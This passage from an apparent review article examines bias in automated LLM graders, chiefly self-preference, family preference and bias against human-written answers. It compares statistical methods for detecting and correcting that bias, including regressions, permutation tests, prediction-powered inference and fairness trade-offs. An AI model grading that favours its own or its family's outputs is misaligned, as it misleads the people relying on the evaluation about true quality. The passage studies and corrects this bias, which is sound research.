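The experts' gap is 0.1 points and the grader's is 0.5, so the expert-adjusted gap is 0.4. A regression gives the same answer here, and it can also handle many graders, sources and questions at once and show how uncertain the estimate is. Dubois and colleagues add terms to their regression one at a time.

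The simplest version has an overall average and a term for the grader, which measures only leniency or strictness. The next version adds a term for the source, so that a difference between sources isn't mistaken for leniency. The last one adds a grader-by-source term:

score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × source + β₃ × grader × source

Here "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the experts, and "source" is +1 for a model and −1 for a person. In the example, β₀ is 3.85, β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.15 and β₃ is 0.1. For model-written answers, the formula gives the automated grader's average as 3.85 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 4.4.

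The automated grader scores 0.6 points higher than the experts on average, which is twice β₁ because the two codes are two units apart. The bias of 0.4 points is four times β₃ because it is a difference between two differences. Twice β₂ is 0.3, the average of the experts' gap of 0.1 and the biased grader's gap of 0.5, so β₂ is not a clean measure of quality.

A regression on real scores needs a few more terms. Some questions are harder than others, so Dubois and colleagues include a term for each question. With several experts and several automated graders, they estimate each grader's strictness separately, assuming that the experts' strictness clusters around one average and the automated graders' around another. This assumption keeps an expert who graded only a few answers from getting an extreme estimate. If everyone scores the same answers, the regression also needs a term for each answer,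 because scores for the same answer will be related.

Scores such as 1 to 5 are also categories, and going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 2 to 3. Dubois and colleagues therefore assume that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the visible scores. For example, an answer between the third and fourth cutpoints gets a 4. The regression estimates the cutpoints along with its other parameters. Its coefficients are in the units of the hidden scale, so researchers have to convert them into points to see how large a bias is.

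This handles uneven steps, but it can't correct for a grader that gives every model-written answer full marks, as Llama did for the creativity of short stories. We can't tell from those scores how far above the top cutpoint the answers are.

Dubois and colleagues test for bias by fitting the regression with and without the grader-by-source term and checking which version better predicts scores left out of the fitting. They then look at the range of plausible values for the term. In their simulated example of self-preference, the ranges they compared partly overlapped, and they conclude that more data would be needed.

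### Two other regressions

Dubois and colleagues treat the experts as one more set of graders. Spiliopoulou and colleagues and Gonzalez and colleagues instead use the experts' score to predict the automated grader's, then check whether the answer's source adds anything. The three models differ in several ways:

| | Dubois and colleagues | Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Gonzalez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
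| Experts' scores | Scores to explain, like the grader's | A measure of quality | A measure of quality |
| Differences between graders | Strictness | Strictness, and how strongly scores follow quality | Strictness |
| Term for bias | Any grader with any source | Separate terms for the grader's own answers and its family's | One term for the family, including the grader's own answers |
| Term for each item | Each question | None | Each proof |

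The second row of the table matters when a grader understates differences in quality, because the model by Spiliopoulou and colleagues corrects for this in each grader separately.

The last row matters when all the graders share a bias, because the term for each proof absorbs it. This suits a test of family preference, but all automated graders may prefer model-written text, and the test would miss that shared preference. To detect it, a study needs human-written answers and a separate term for human authorship.

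### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids most of a regression's assumptions. Petrov and colleagues used one to test whether graders favoured OpenAI's solutions. For each solution, they subtracted the experts' score from the automated grader's. They then subtracted the average difference for all other solutions from the average difference for OpenAI's.

To find out how large a gap chance could produce, they randomly shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. If the labels made no difference, the real gap should look like a typical shuffled one, so a real gap larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

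A study should report the real gap in points and the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large. Petrov and colleagues' formula instead divides the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps by the grader's average score. That would measure how large a gap chance can produce rather than the size of the bias. One of their published figures is also negative, which this formula should not produce, so the 41.3% reported for o4-mini is not a reliable measure of its bias.

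It is safer to shuffle the labels of whole models than those of individual solutions. The study's 264 solutions came from only 11 models, and all of a model's solutions share its style. Shuffling the labels of individual solutions treats them as independent, which makes chance gaps look smaller than they are. There are only 330 ways to choose four models out of 11, so a computer can try them all. By this stricter test, o4-mini's gap is still unlikely to be chance (0.9%), but Claude 3.7's could be (6.7%).

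If people and models answer the same questions, the test should swap the "human" and "model" labels within each question. Suppose there are eight questions, each with one human and one model answer, and the grader favours the model's answer more than the experts do on every question. Each pair can keep its labels or swap them, which gives 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Only two of these have the grader favouring the same label on all eight questions, so a result this one-sided would occur by chance at most 0.8% of the time.

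A permutation test shows only that the grader-minus-expert differences depend on the source. It can't show why.

### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the experts as the standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how reliable that standard is. HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion, such as referring an emergency to a hospital. Two physicians usually judged each case.

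Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. Adjusting for each physician's strictness would therefore help very little. Removing the verdicts of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

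More verdicts on each answer would help, and so would better questions. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question left out needed information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is one of the few causes that researchers can remove before a test begins.

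Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on those in between. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested a grader only on pairs of answers where every clinician had made the same choice, 576 in all. Such a test shows whether a grader can recognise a clear difference, but it leaves out close pairs, where bias can most easily change the grader's choice. A test for source bias should keep the disputed answers and record how the experts split.

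### When experts and ordinary readers want different things

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied why some experiments find that AI writes better fiction than people and others find the opposite. They combined five collections, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, including critics, literature students and members of the public.

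For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in mood. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices. One group, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, variety of expression and the story's emotional course.

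This fits the pattern in earlier studies, where ordinary readers often preferred the AI's stories and literary experts preferred the human's. But the experts mostly read work by professionals, such as stories from *The New Yorker*, while many of the ordinary readers read work by average writers, so the writers' skill could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in one study ordinary readers preferred AI-written texts even to those by famous authors.

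Whether a grader looks biased can depend on which readers it is compared with. Suppose a grader scores AI-written stories half a point above human-written ones. If ordinary readers do the same, the expert-adjusted gap (the grader's preference minus the readers') is zero. If critics score the human-written stories half a point higher, the gap is one point. Averaging the two groups would give a gap of half a point, which is wrong for both. Researchers should choose the group whose judgement the grader is meant to replace, and report any others separately.

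### When errors in expert scores look like bias

Random errors by experts do not change the expert-adjusted gap on average, because they cancel out over many answers. But in a regression that uses expert scores to measure quality, these errors cause part of any real quality difference between the sources to be counted as bias.

The size of this error depends on reliability, the share of the variation in expert scores within a source that reflects real quality. With reliability r, the regression mistakes a fraction 1 − r of the real difference in quality for bias, if the grader follows true quality point for point. Suppose models' answers are half a point better than people's, and an unbiased grader scores both correctly:

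| Experts averaged for each answer | Reliability | Apparent bias in favour of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 points |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.08 points |

This could matter for the small self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. Their raters' agreement of 0.28 implies that the average of three raters has a reliability of only about 0.54. If so, nearly half of any real difference in quality would look like bias. A model whose answers were truly 0.04 better than the others' would seem to favour itself by about 0.02, the size of the effect they reported. However, they found much the same pattern when they used other models' scores instead of human ones.

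The expert-adjusted gap has its own weakness, since it goes wrong when a grader understates differences. The two errors point in opposite directions, which is useful. Let b be the true bias, D the real difference in quality between the sources, and β the number of points by which the grader's score rises for each point of true quality. Then, on average:

expert-adjusted gap = b + (β − 1) × D

regression estimate = b + β × (1 − r) × D

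If b is 0.3, D is 0.5, β is 0.8 and r is 0.75, the expert-adjusted gap is 0.2 and the regression estimate is 0.4. The true bias, b, lies between the two whenever β is between 0 and 1 and the experts' errors are random, so it makes sense to report both. When D is zero, both equal b, so it helps to choose sources of similar average quality.

Neither method can correct an error that the experts share, and adding more experts only makes the wrong standard more precise.

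### Two medical tests

HealthBench includes one of the largest published checks of an automated grader. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets criteria that physicians wrote, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas report an agreement score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement, and "met" and "not met" verdicts count equally. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 3,000 of the physicians' examples and found an agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians.

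Each of the 29,511 cases in the check is one response judged against one criterion, so the number of separate responses is smaller. The check also covered only 34 criteria.

OpenAI used the same grader, GPT-4.1, to score physicians' answers and compared them with the models' answers. Judging whether that comparison was fair requires knowing how often the grader agreed with physicians about physician-written answers. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the task as judging models' responses, and none of their nine analyses separates responses by author, so there is no clear evidence that the check included any physician-written responses. If it did not, the grader could be biased against physicians' writing and still reach an agreement of 0.709.

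*JHealthBench-L* documents a smaller check more clearly. Two physicians judged one response in each of 77 cases, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements, producing 997 reference verdicts. The two physicians had agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both judged in the same wording. Qwen3.8-27B agreed best with the reference verdicts and became the main grader, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second grader.

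The safest conclusion from Hisada and colleagues' results is that the Qwen grader was about as good as one physician. Its agreement with the settled verdicts was 0.851, and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 on the same measure. That comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the standard. Hisada and colleagues also report that the grader's 0.851 exceeded the agreement of 0.756 between the physicians, but that lower figure measures how often the physicians agreed with each other before the verdicts were settled, so the two aren't comparable.

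All 77 responses came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. The set contains no human-written or Qwen answers, so it can't show how any grader treats human-written answers or whether the Qwen grader favours Qwen's.

When the grader and a model under test come from the same developer, Hisada and colleagues also report the model's rank according to the second grader. This shows whether the rank depends on the choice of grader, but not which grader is right. The rule also doesn't count four of the 18 models in the main comparison as Qwen models, because another group made them by training Qwen3 further on Japanese text. They may still write like Qwen, and graders can favour models that learned from text written by the grader's own model family.

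Adding answers from physicians and from Qwen to the standard would close both gaps. The researchers budgeted 15 minutes for each physician to review a case and judge its response. At that rate, having two physicians judge each of 112 more responses would take 56 hours in total, not counting the time to write the responses.

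## What reduces the bias?

The most dependable remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of answers from each source, calculate the automated grader's average error for that source, and subtract it from the source's average score. This works for both biases, whatever their cause. Other remedies change the grader, its instructions or its scores. Some greatly reduce self-preference, but none of the experiments below tested whether they make grading fairer to human authors who compete with models.

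### Choosing other graders

The simplest way to prevent self-preference is not to let a model grade its own answers. Choosing a grader from a family with no model in the comparison should also prevent most family preference, though the grader may still favour a model that was trained on text the grader wrote. Neither step helps human authors if the new grader also prefers model-written text. In the study of feedback to students, a different grader showed the same bias.

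When every suitable grader belongs to a family under test, researchers can average the scores of a panel. Suppose three graders come from families A, B and C. Each adds 0.9 points to any model-written answer and another 0.3 to answers from its own family:

| Who wrote the answer | Extra points from grader A alone | Extra points from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| A model from family A | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| A model from family B or C | 0.9 | 1.0 |
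| A model from another family | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A person | 0 | 0 |

The panel treats the three families alike and cuts family A's advantage over an outside model from 0.3 points to 0.1. But human-written answers still trail by at least 0.9 points, because averaging cannot remove a bias that every member shares.

In the physics experiment, all four graders favoured the models' plans, with expert-adjusted gaps of about 0.89, 0.95, 1.03 and 0.54 points. A panel of all four would have a gap of about 0.85, larger than the least biased grader's 0.54. The four graders came from only two developers, so a more varied panel might do somewhat better.

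Panels work well for comparing models with one another. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 100 open-ended prompts and then judged one another's answers in pairs. The ratings from a single grader had an average correlation of 0.65 with ratings based on human verdicts. Averaging the ratings of all ten graders raised the correlation to 0.89. These correlations are based on only ten models, and the test included no human-written answers.

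### Removing differences in format and length

If a grader overvalues headings and bullet points, stripping them from every answer should remove the advantage they give. Soumik recommends this but did not test it. In the closest evidence, Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference in small models by having both answers rewritten in one style. Telling the grader to ignore style is less reliable, since graders given that instruction in the experiment on informal essays still marked those essays down.

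Removing formatting could help human authors too, if they use less of it than models do. In the physics experiment, correcting the language of the human plans did not close the gap.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, five graders correctly preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Setting the same length limit for every source before anyone writes avoids this problem.

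Another option is a statistical adjustment that estimates how a grader's preference changes with the difference in length between two answers, then predicts the verdict for answers of equal length. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested this adjustment and three other existing methods on five collections of human preferences. None of the four typically reduced length-related errors by more than about 22%.

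### Asking the grader to reason first

Many developers ask a grader to analyse both answers step by step before it gives a verdict. In Soumik's tests, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's margin of preference for Markdown formatting from 76 percentage points to 60, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 68 to 49. Both still favoured Markdown far more than people did.

Reasoning also made some graders favour longer answers. On 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, GPT-4o went from favouring the shorter answer by 4 points to favouring the longer one by 26. Claude went from favouring the shorter answer by 12 points to favouring the longer one by 6. If models write longer answers than people do, this could increase a bias against human authors.

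A grader can also become more accurate without becoming less biased. Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning with a detailed rubric and asked for a verdict on each pair of chatbot answers in both orders. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain in the study, but its margin in favour of Markdown rose from 68 to 73 points.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

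Yang and colleagues measured self-preference in 20 models and tested a remedy on four models that strongly favoured their own answers. The grader chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict. The answer that won at least three of the five won the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style may sway a general impression but is less likely to decide a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

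Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, and the graders were still about as good at recognising clearly better answers. But most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The 31.5% figure implies that the other three models improved by an average of only 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Step-by-step reasoning did worse than the five separate choices and sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

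Splitting the judgement into separate scores may not protect human authors. The graders in the physics and short-story experiments also scored separate qualities, and they still overrated model-written work. But neither study made graders choose between two answers, so neither tests this remedy directly.

### Writing a more exact rubric

A more exact rubric should leave less to the grader's impression. Dev and colleagues compared several ways of writing the grading instructions, using answers that experts had already graded. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error, as a percentage of the scoring scale, on two of their four tests. One used school essays, and the other used models' replies to harmful requests, which graders scored by how far the model had complied.

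| Instructions | School essays | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Rubric that a model rewrote in more detail | 13.1% | 43.6% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on invented examples | 20.2% | 46.9% |

The ordinary rubric did about as well as any other on the essays and far better on the replies. A checklist that the grader marked one item at a time seemed to help smaller models with biology questions. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%.

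These figures measure accuracy, not source bias. An appendix on grader bias charts leniency, meaning whether each model and method scored too high or too low overall. Students wrote all the essays and models produced all the other work, so none of the four tests could compare human and model authors on the same task. A clear rubric is still worth having, but these results give no reason to expect a more detailed one to make a grader fairer.

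Examples in the prompt can also affect leniency. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of "yes" verdicts in the graded examples shown to a pass/fail grader, but kept the answers to be graded the same. When most of the example verdicts were "yes", the grader passed far more answers than people did, which raised the measured accuracy on one set of questions by 26.8 percentage points. Balancing the examples removed this effect. Examples skewed towards "no" did not make the grader too strict.

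### Pulling graders towards their consensus

A panel is expensive because every member has to grade every answer. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, UDA, which needs no human grades and adjusts a single grader's verdicts to bring its ratings closer to the panel's average.

UDA works on Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses. Normally, every comparison can move a rating by the same maximum amount. UDA changes that amount for each comparison and can also turn a win into a partial win. The adjustments depend on how similar the two answers are to each other and to an answer the grader wrote, so a vote for an answer very like the grader's own can count for less.

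Before UDA's adjustment, graders rated their own answers between 21% below and 56% above the average from the other graders. Afterwards, they rated them between 15% below and 4% above. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The plain average of all ten graders had a higher correlation, 0.89, so UDA is mainly useful to someone who can't afford to run a panel each time.

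When the researchers removed the comparisons to the grader's own answer, the graders agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. Agreement between graders is therefore poor evidence that a remedy has worked.

Zhang and colleagues use a simplified formula to explain why moving towards the consensus reduces bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias of all graders

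Here α is between 0 and 1. If one grader has an unusually large bias, the formula brings it closer to the average. But if every grader overrates model-written text by the same amount, the average bias equals that amount and the formula changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most graders share. UDA therefore reduces self-preference, and possibly family preference, but not a shared bias against human authors.

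### Correcting the grader's confidence

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduces CallM, a method that learns from human verdicts instead of from other graders. The grader outputs its confidence that one answer is better, and CallM searches for groups of comparisons in which that confidence is usually too high or too low. Suppose that in 100 comparisons a grader is 60% confident in an answer from its own model family, but people prefer that answer in only 45. CallM would lower the grader's confidence to about 45%, which reverses the verdict.

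CallM searches for such groups in a numerical summary of the two texts, so researchers don't have to list every bias in advance. With one open-weight grader, it typically reduced errors linked to model family by about 46%, compared with at most 31% for the other methods. However, those methods were designed to address the order or length of the answers, not family preference. The error measure includes both underconfidence and overconfidence, so a 46% reduction does not mean 46% less favouritism. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

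The method needs many human verdicts. The remaining family error was 2.6% on a collection of 53,800 comparisons and 11.9% on one of 709, although estimates from small groups are also noisier. Giving CallM direct information about which answers were longer reduced the remaining length error by about a third on average, but information about which answers came from the grader's family helped only slightly.

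In principle, researchers could label which answers people wrote and use CallM to correct a bias against them in the same way. The paper did not test this, and it warns that the correction may not protect groups missing from the human verdicts. If all the verdicts compare one model with another, they provide no direct evidence of how the grader treats human-written answers.

### Changing the grader's internals

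In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by changing a grader's internal activations. The grader, a small Llama model, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers calculated the typical difference between the grader's activations when it wrongly favoured its own summary and when it judged fairly. They then added that difference, called a steering vector, to the activations during grading. They also tried a second method, which searches directly for a vector that makes the model give the desired verdict.

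The best vectors reversed 97% of the grader's unjustified votes for itself, but they also reversed many of its justified ones:

| Remedy | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from average differences | 97% | 87% |
| Vector from direct search | 97% | 47% |
| Extra training | 49% | 11% |

(The vectors in the table come from tests in which the grader did not know which summary was its own.)

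The vector from average differences mostly just made the grader vote against itself. The vector from direct search left more of the justified votes unchanged, but it also reversed half of the grader's correct votes for GPT-3.5. Extra training corrected fewer errors and did much less damage, though the researchers seem to have trained on all their examples, which may make the result look better than it is. A prompt that reminded the grader about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified votes.

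Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't give to outsiders. A similar vector might reduce a preference for model-written text, but this experiment covered only summaries by two models.

### Correcting the averages with expert grades

All these methods try to make the grader less biased. The alternative is to leave the grader as it is, measure its error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to do this, which combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions from a model. It makes no assumptions about how the model works. For grading, the formula is:

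corrected average = grader's average − grader's average error in the expert-graded sample

The error for each answer is the grader's score minus the experts' score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for pass/fail grading, the corrected figure is right on average with any sample size, as long as the sample represents the answers being tested.

Take an invented test with 1,100 human-written and 1,100 model-written answers, scored from 1 to 5. Experts grade a random 100 from each source, and the automated grader scores everything:

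| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's average on the 1,000 other answers | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Grader's average on the sample of 100 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Experts' average on the same sample | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Grader's average error | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Corrected average | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The grader put the models half a point ahead, but the corrected gap is only 0.1.

The correction works only if researchers estimate the error separately for each source. Subtracting the average error over both samples, 0.6, from each source's average score gives 3.3 for people and 3.8 for models, so the gap is still half a point. This removes the grader's average leniency but none of its source bias. Separate corrections remove the expert-adjusted gap, which is the difference between the two errors (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). To correct for family preference, researchers would need a sample from each model in the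 comparison.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which human grades change the conclusion. A student wants to know whether a "plain writing" setting improves a chatbot. The automated grader rewards length, and the setting makes answers shorter, so the grader's scores show no benefit. The student then grades 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. Using these grades to correct the automated scores for each version separately shows that the setting does help.

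Fifteen answers will not always be enough. The uncertainty in a corrected average has two parts:

variance = (variance of the grader's scores) / N + (variance of the grader's errors) / n

N is the number of answers that only the grader scored, and n is the number in the expert sample. Suppose that in the invented test the standard deviation is 0.8 for the grader's scores, 0.6 for its errors and 1.0 for the experts' scores. Each corrected average then has a standard error of 0.065 points, compared with 0.1 for the experts' sample alone. Without the grader, experts would need to grade about 236 answers per source, instead of 100, to get the same precision.

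Even so, the corrected gap of 0.1 points is uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction, so the test could not show which source was better. Even an unlimited number of automated grades would reduce the standard error of each average only from 0.065 to 0.06, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample.

An inaccurate grader can make the result worse than using the experts alone. If the standard deviation of its errors were 1.2, the standard error in the example would be about 0.12. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the grader. For an average score, the method is equivalent to:

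corrected average = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the other answers − grader's average on the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the original formula, which gives 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8), or 3.5, for the human-written answers. When λ is 0, the formula doesn't use the grader's scores. The method sets λ from the data, with a lower value for a less accurate grader.

Researchers have begun to use this approach with language-model graders. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings such as search results, where people judge individual documents but the score is for the whole list. It tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

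The answers that experts grade must be a random sample from each source. If experts grade only the short or easy answers, the correction may be wrong for the rest. A new model needs its own sample too, because the grader's error on an older model may not apply to it. The correction will not remove any bias the experts have.

The correction also applies only to a source's average score. It works for comparing models with each other or with people, but it cannot fix one student's mark, because the grader may have underrated that essay by a full point or not at all.

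## What would fair grading across sources require?

Fair grading requires at least that equally good answers get the same score on average, whoever wrote them. Users of the grades may also want error rates to be equal across sources, a pass to be equally reliable for every source, or the sources to be ranked correctly. An imperfect grader generally can't meet all of these requirements when one source writes more good answers than another, so which one matters most depends on how people use the grades.

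| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Equal scores for equal quality | At each level of quality, answers from every source get the same average score |
| Equal error rates | A good answer has the same chance of passing whatever its source, and so does a bad one |
| Same meaning of a pass | A passed answer is equally likely to be good whatever its source |
| Correct ranking | The source with better answers gets the higher average score or pass rate |

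The least demanding requirement is that the grader ranks the sources correctly. A grader that adds 0.3 points to every model-written answer still ranks the models correctly against one another. It also ranks them correctly against people if the models' answers really are better.

### Why the requirements conflict

Suppose experts judge 80% of model-written answers and 40% of human-written answers to be good. An automated grader passes 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones from both sources. With 100 answers from each, the results are:

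| | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that pass | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Bad answers that pass | 4 of 20 | 12 of 60 |
| All answers that pass | 76 | 48 |
| Share of passed answers that are good | 95% | 75% |
| Share of failed answers that are good | 33% | 8% |

The error rates are equal, but a pass is much better evidence of quality for a model's answer than for a person's, because there are 60 bad human answers the grader could wrongly pass and only 20 bad model answers. A fail is weaker evidence of a bad answer when a model wrote it, since a third of the failed model answers are good.

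Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why this happens. Applied to grading, it is:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × T

For each source, p is the share of answers that are good, T is the share of good answers that pass, F is the share of bad answers that pass, and V is the share of passed answers that are good. If two sources have the same V and T but different p, they must also have different F, unless the grader never passes a bad answer.

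Suppose the grader in the example still passes 90% of good human answers, but a passed human answer must be as reliable as a passed model answer. The formula then gives an F of about 3%, so the grader could pass only 2 of the 60 bad human answers. It would still pass 20% of bad model answers, so a bad answer would be six times as likely to pass if a model wrote it.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants in the data and 39% for white ones.

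Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for graders that give probabilities. Their first condition is that within each source, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 should be good, and likewise for other scores. The second is that good answers should have the same average score in every source, and the third is that bad answers should too. All three can hold only if the grader predicts perfectly or every source has the same share of good answers. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of these cases. The proof covers any method of scoring, so replacing the automated grader with experts would not avoid the conflict.

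If a grader has the same error rates for every source and passes good answers more often than bad ones, it ranks the sources correctly, because the source with the larger share of good answers always has the higher pass rate. In the example, the pass rates of 76% and 48% put the models first, though the 28-point gap understates their real lead of 40 points.

A grader can rank sources wrongly even when a pass means the same thing for each source. Suppose source A has 60 good answers out of 100 and source B has 50 out of 100. The grader passes 36 good and 4 bad answers from A, and 45 good and 5 bad answers from B. For each source, 90% of the passed answers are good, yet B gets 50 passes and A gets only 40, even though A has more good answers.

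The requirements do not conflict when the sources are equally good, as they were in the physics experiment, so these results do not justify the bias found there.

A more accurate grader also reduces the conflict. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the psychologist Richard Darlington showed this in 1971 by asking how strongly a fair test's scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose the correlation between source and quality is 0.2, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, and the variables follow normal distributions. For each score to mean the same thing for every source, the correlation between source and score must be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. For answers of equal quality to get equal scores, it must be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.9 instead, the two figures are 0.22 and 0.18, so the choice between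 the two requirements hardly matters.

### Which requirement suits which use

Researchers in educational testing were debating these requirements in the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that Nancy Cole had proposed the criterion that Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity in 1973. In the same year, Robert Linn described the requirement that a pass mean the same thing for every group. Cole and Linn treated fairness as a property of how people use a test, while some of their contemporaries treated it as a property of the test itself. The debate faded after 1976 without agreement on a single criterion. Cole and Linn's view seems more helpful here, because the same grader can serve one purpose well and another badly.

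A benchmark compares the average scores of different sources, so it mainly needs answers of equal quality to get equal scores, whatever their source. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best model, but a claim that models have reached the level of professionals also depends on the size of the gap between their scores.

Random errors on single answers matter less when comparing sources than when grading an individual student. In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) had two automated graders score 22 models' answers to 47 questions about women's health. The graders chose the same label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) for only 52% of answers, but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.92.

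In admissions, the grade decides what happens to one person, so equal error rates matter more. Above all, applicants with equally good essays should have the same chance of passing. Chouldechova notes that equal pass rates can suit hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may call for admitting racial, gender or geographical groups in equal proportion, but people who write with a chatbot have no similar claim to equal admission. If a programme bans AI, it need not give even a good AI-written essay a chance of passing, but its grader still should not underrate applicants who followed the rule.

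In peer review, readers want accepted papers to be equally reliable whoever wrote them, while authors want equally good papers to have an equal chance of acceptance. If the automated grader makes the final decision, there is a strong case for putting readers first. If it only screens submissions before people review them, giving good papers an equal chance matters more, because reviewers can still catch a bad paper that passes the screening but never see a good one that fails.

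Setting a separate pass mark for each source could make a pass mean the same thing for every source, but authors would then have a reason to lie about using AI. Separate standards are also controversial. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### Does each criterion work the same way for every source?

Educational testing has a stricter version of equal scores for equal quality, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers need to establish it before they compare people with language models on any test. They liken giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their definition is:

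F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ is the true level of whatever the test measures, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. In grading, ξ is the quality of the answer and g is its source. The formula requires answers of equal quality to have the same chance of getting any given score, whatever their source. Equal averages are not enough, because a grader could score human answers correctly on average but far more erratically than model answers.

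Researchers often test this with a simpler model, in which a score is a straight-line function of quality plus random error:

X = α + λ × ξ + ε

If α differs between sources, one source gets a fixed bonus, and if λ differs too, the bonus depends on quality. Suppose α is 0 and λ is 1 for human answers, while α is 2 and λ is 0.6 for model answers. When the true quality is 3, the human answer gets 3 and the model answer gets 3.8, but when it is 5, both get 5. This grader overrates weak model answers but treats excellent ones fairly, so a test that used only excellent answers would miss the bias.

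Test designers apply the same idea to single questions. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) reports that, in a 30-question physics test taken by 520 students, two questions were biased against men and one against women. Comparing total scores could have hidden all three.

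For a grader, the rubric's criteria take the place of the questions. If 90% of model-written answers meet the criterion "gives a follow-up plan", but only 60% of equally good human-written answers do, that criterion favours models. Researchers should find out why before deciding whether to keep it. Models may be better at planning follow-up and worse at something else that matters as much.

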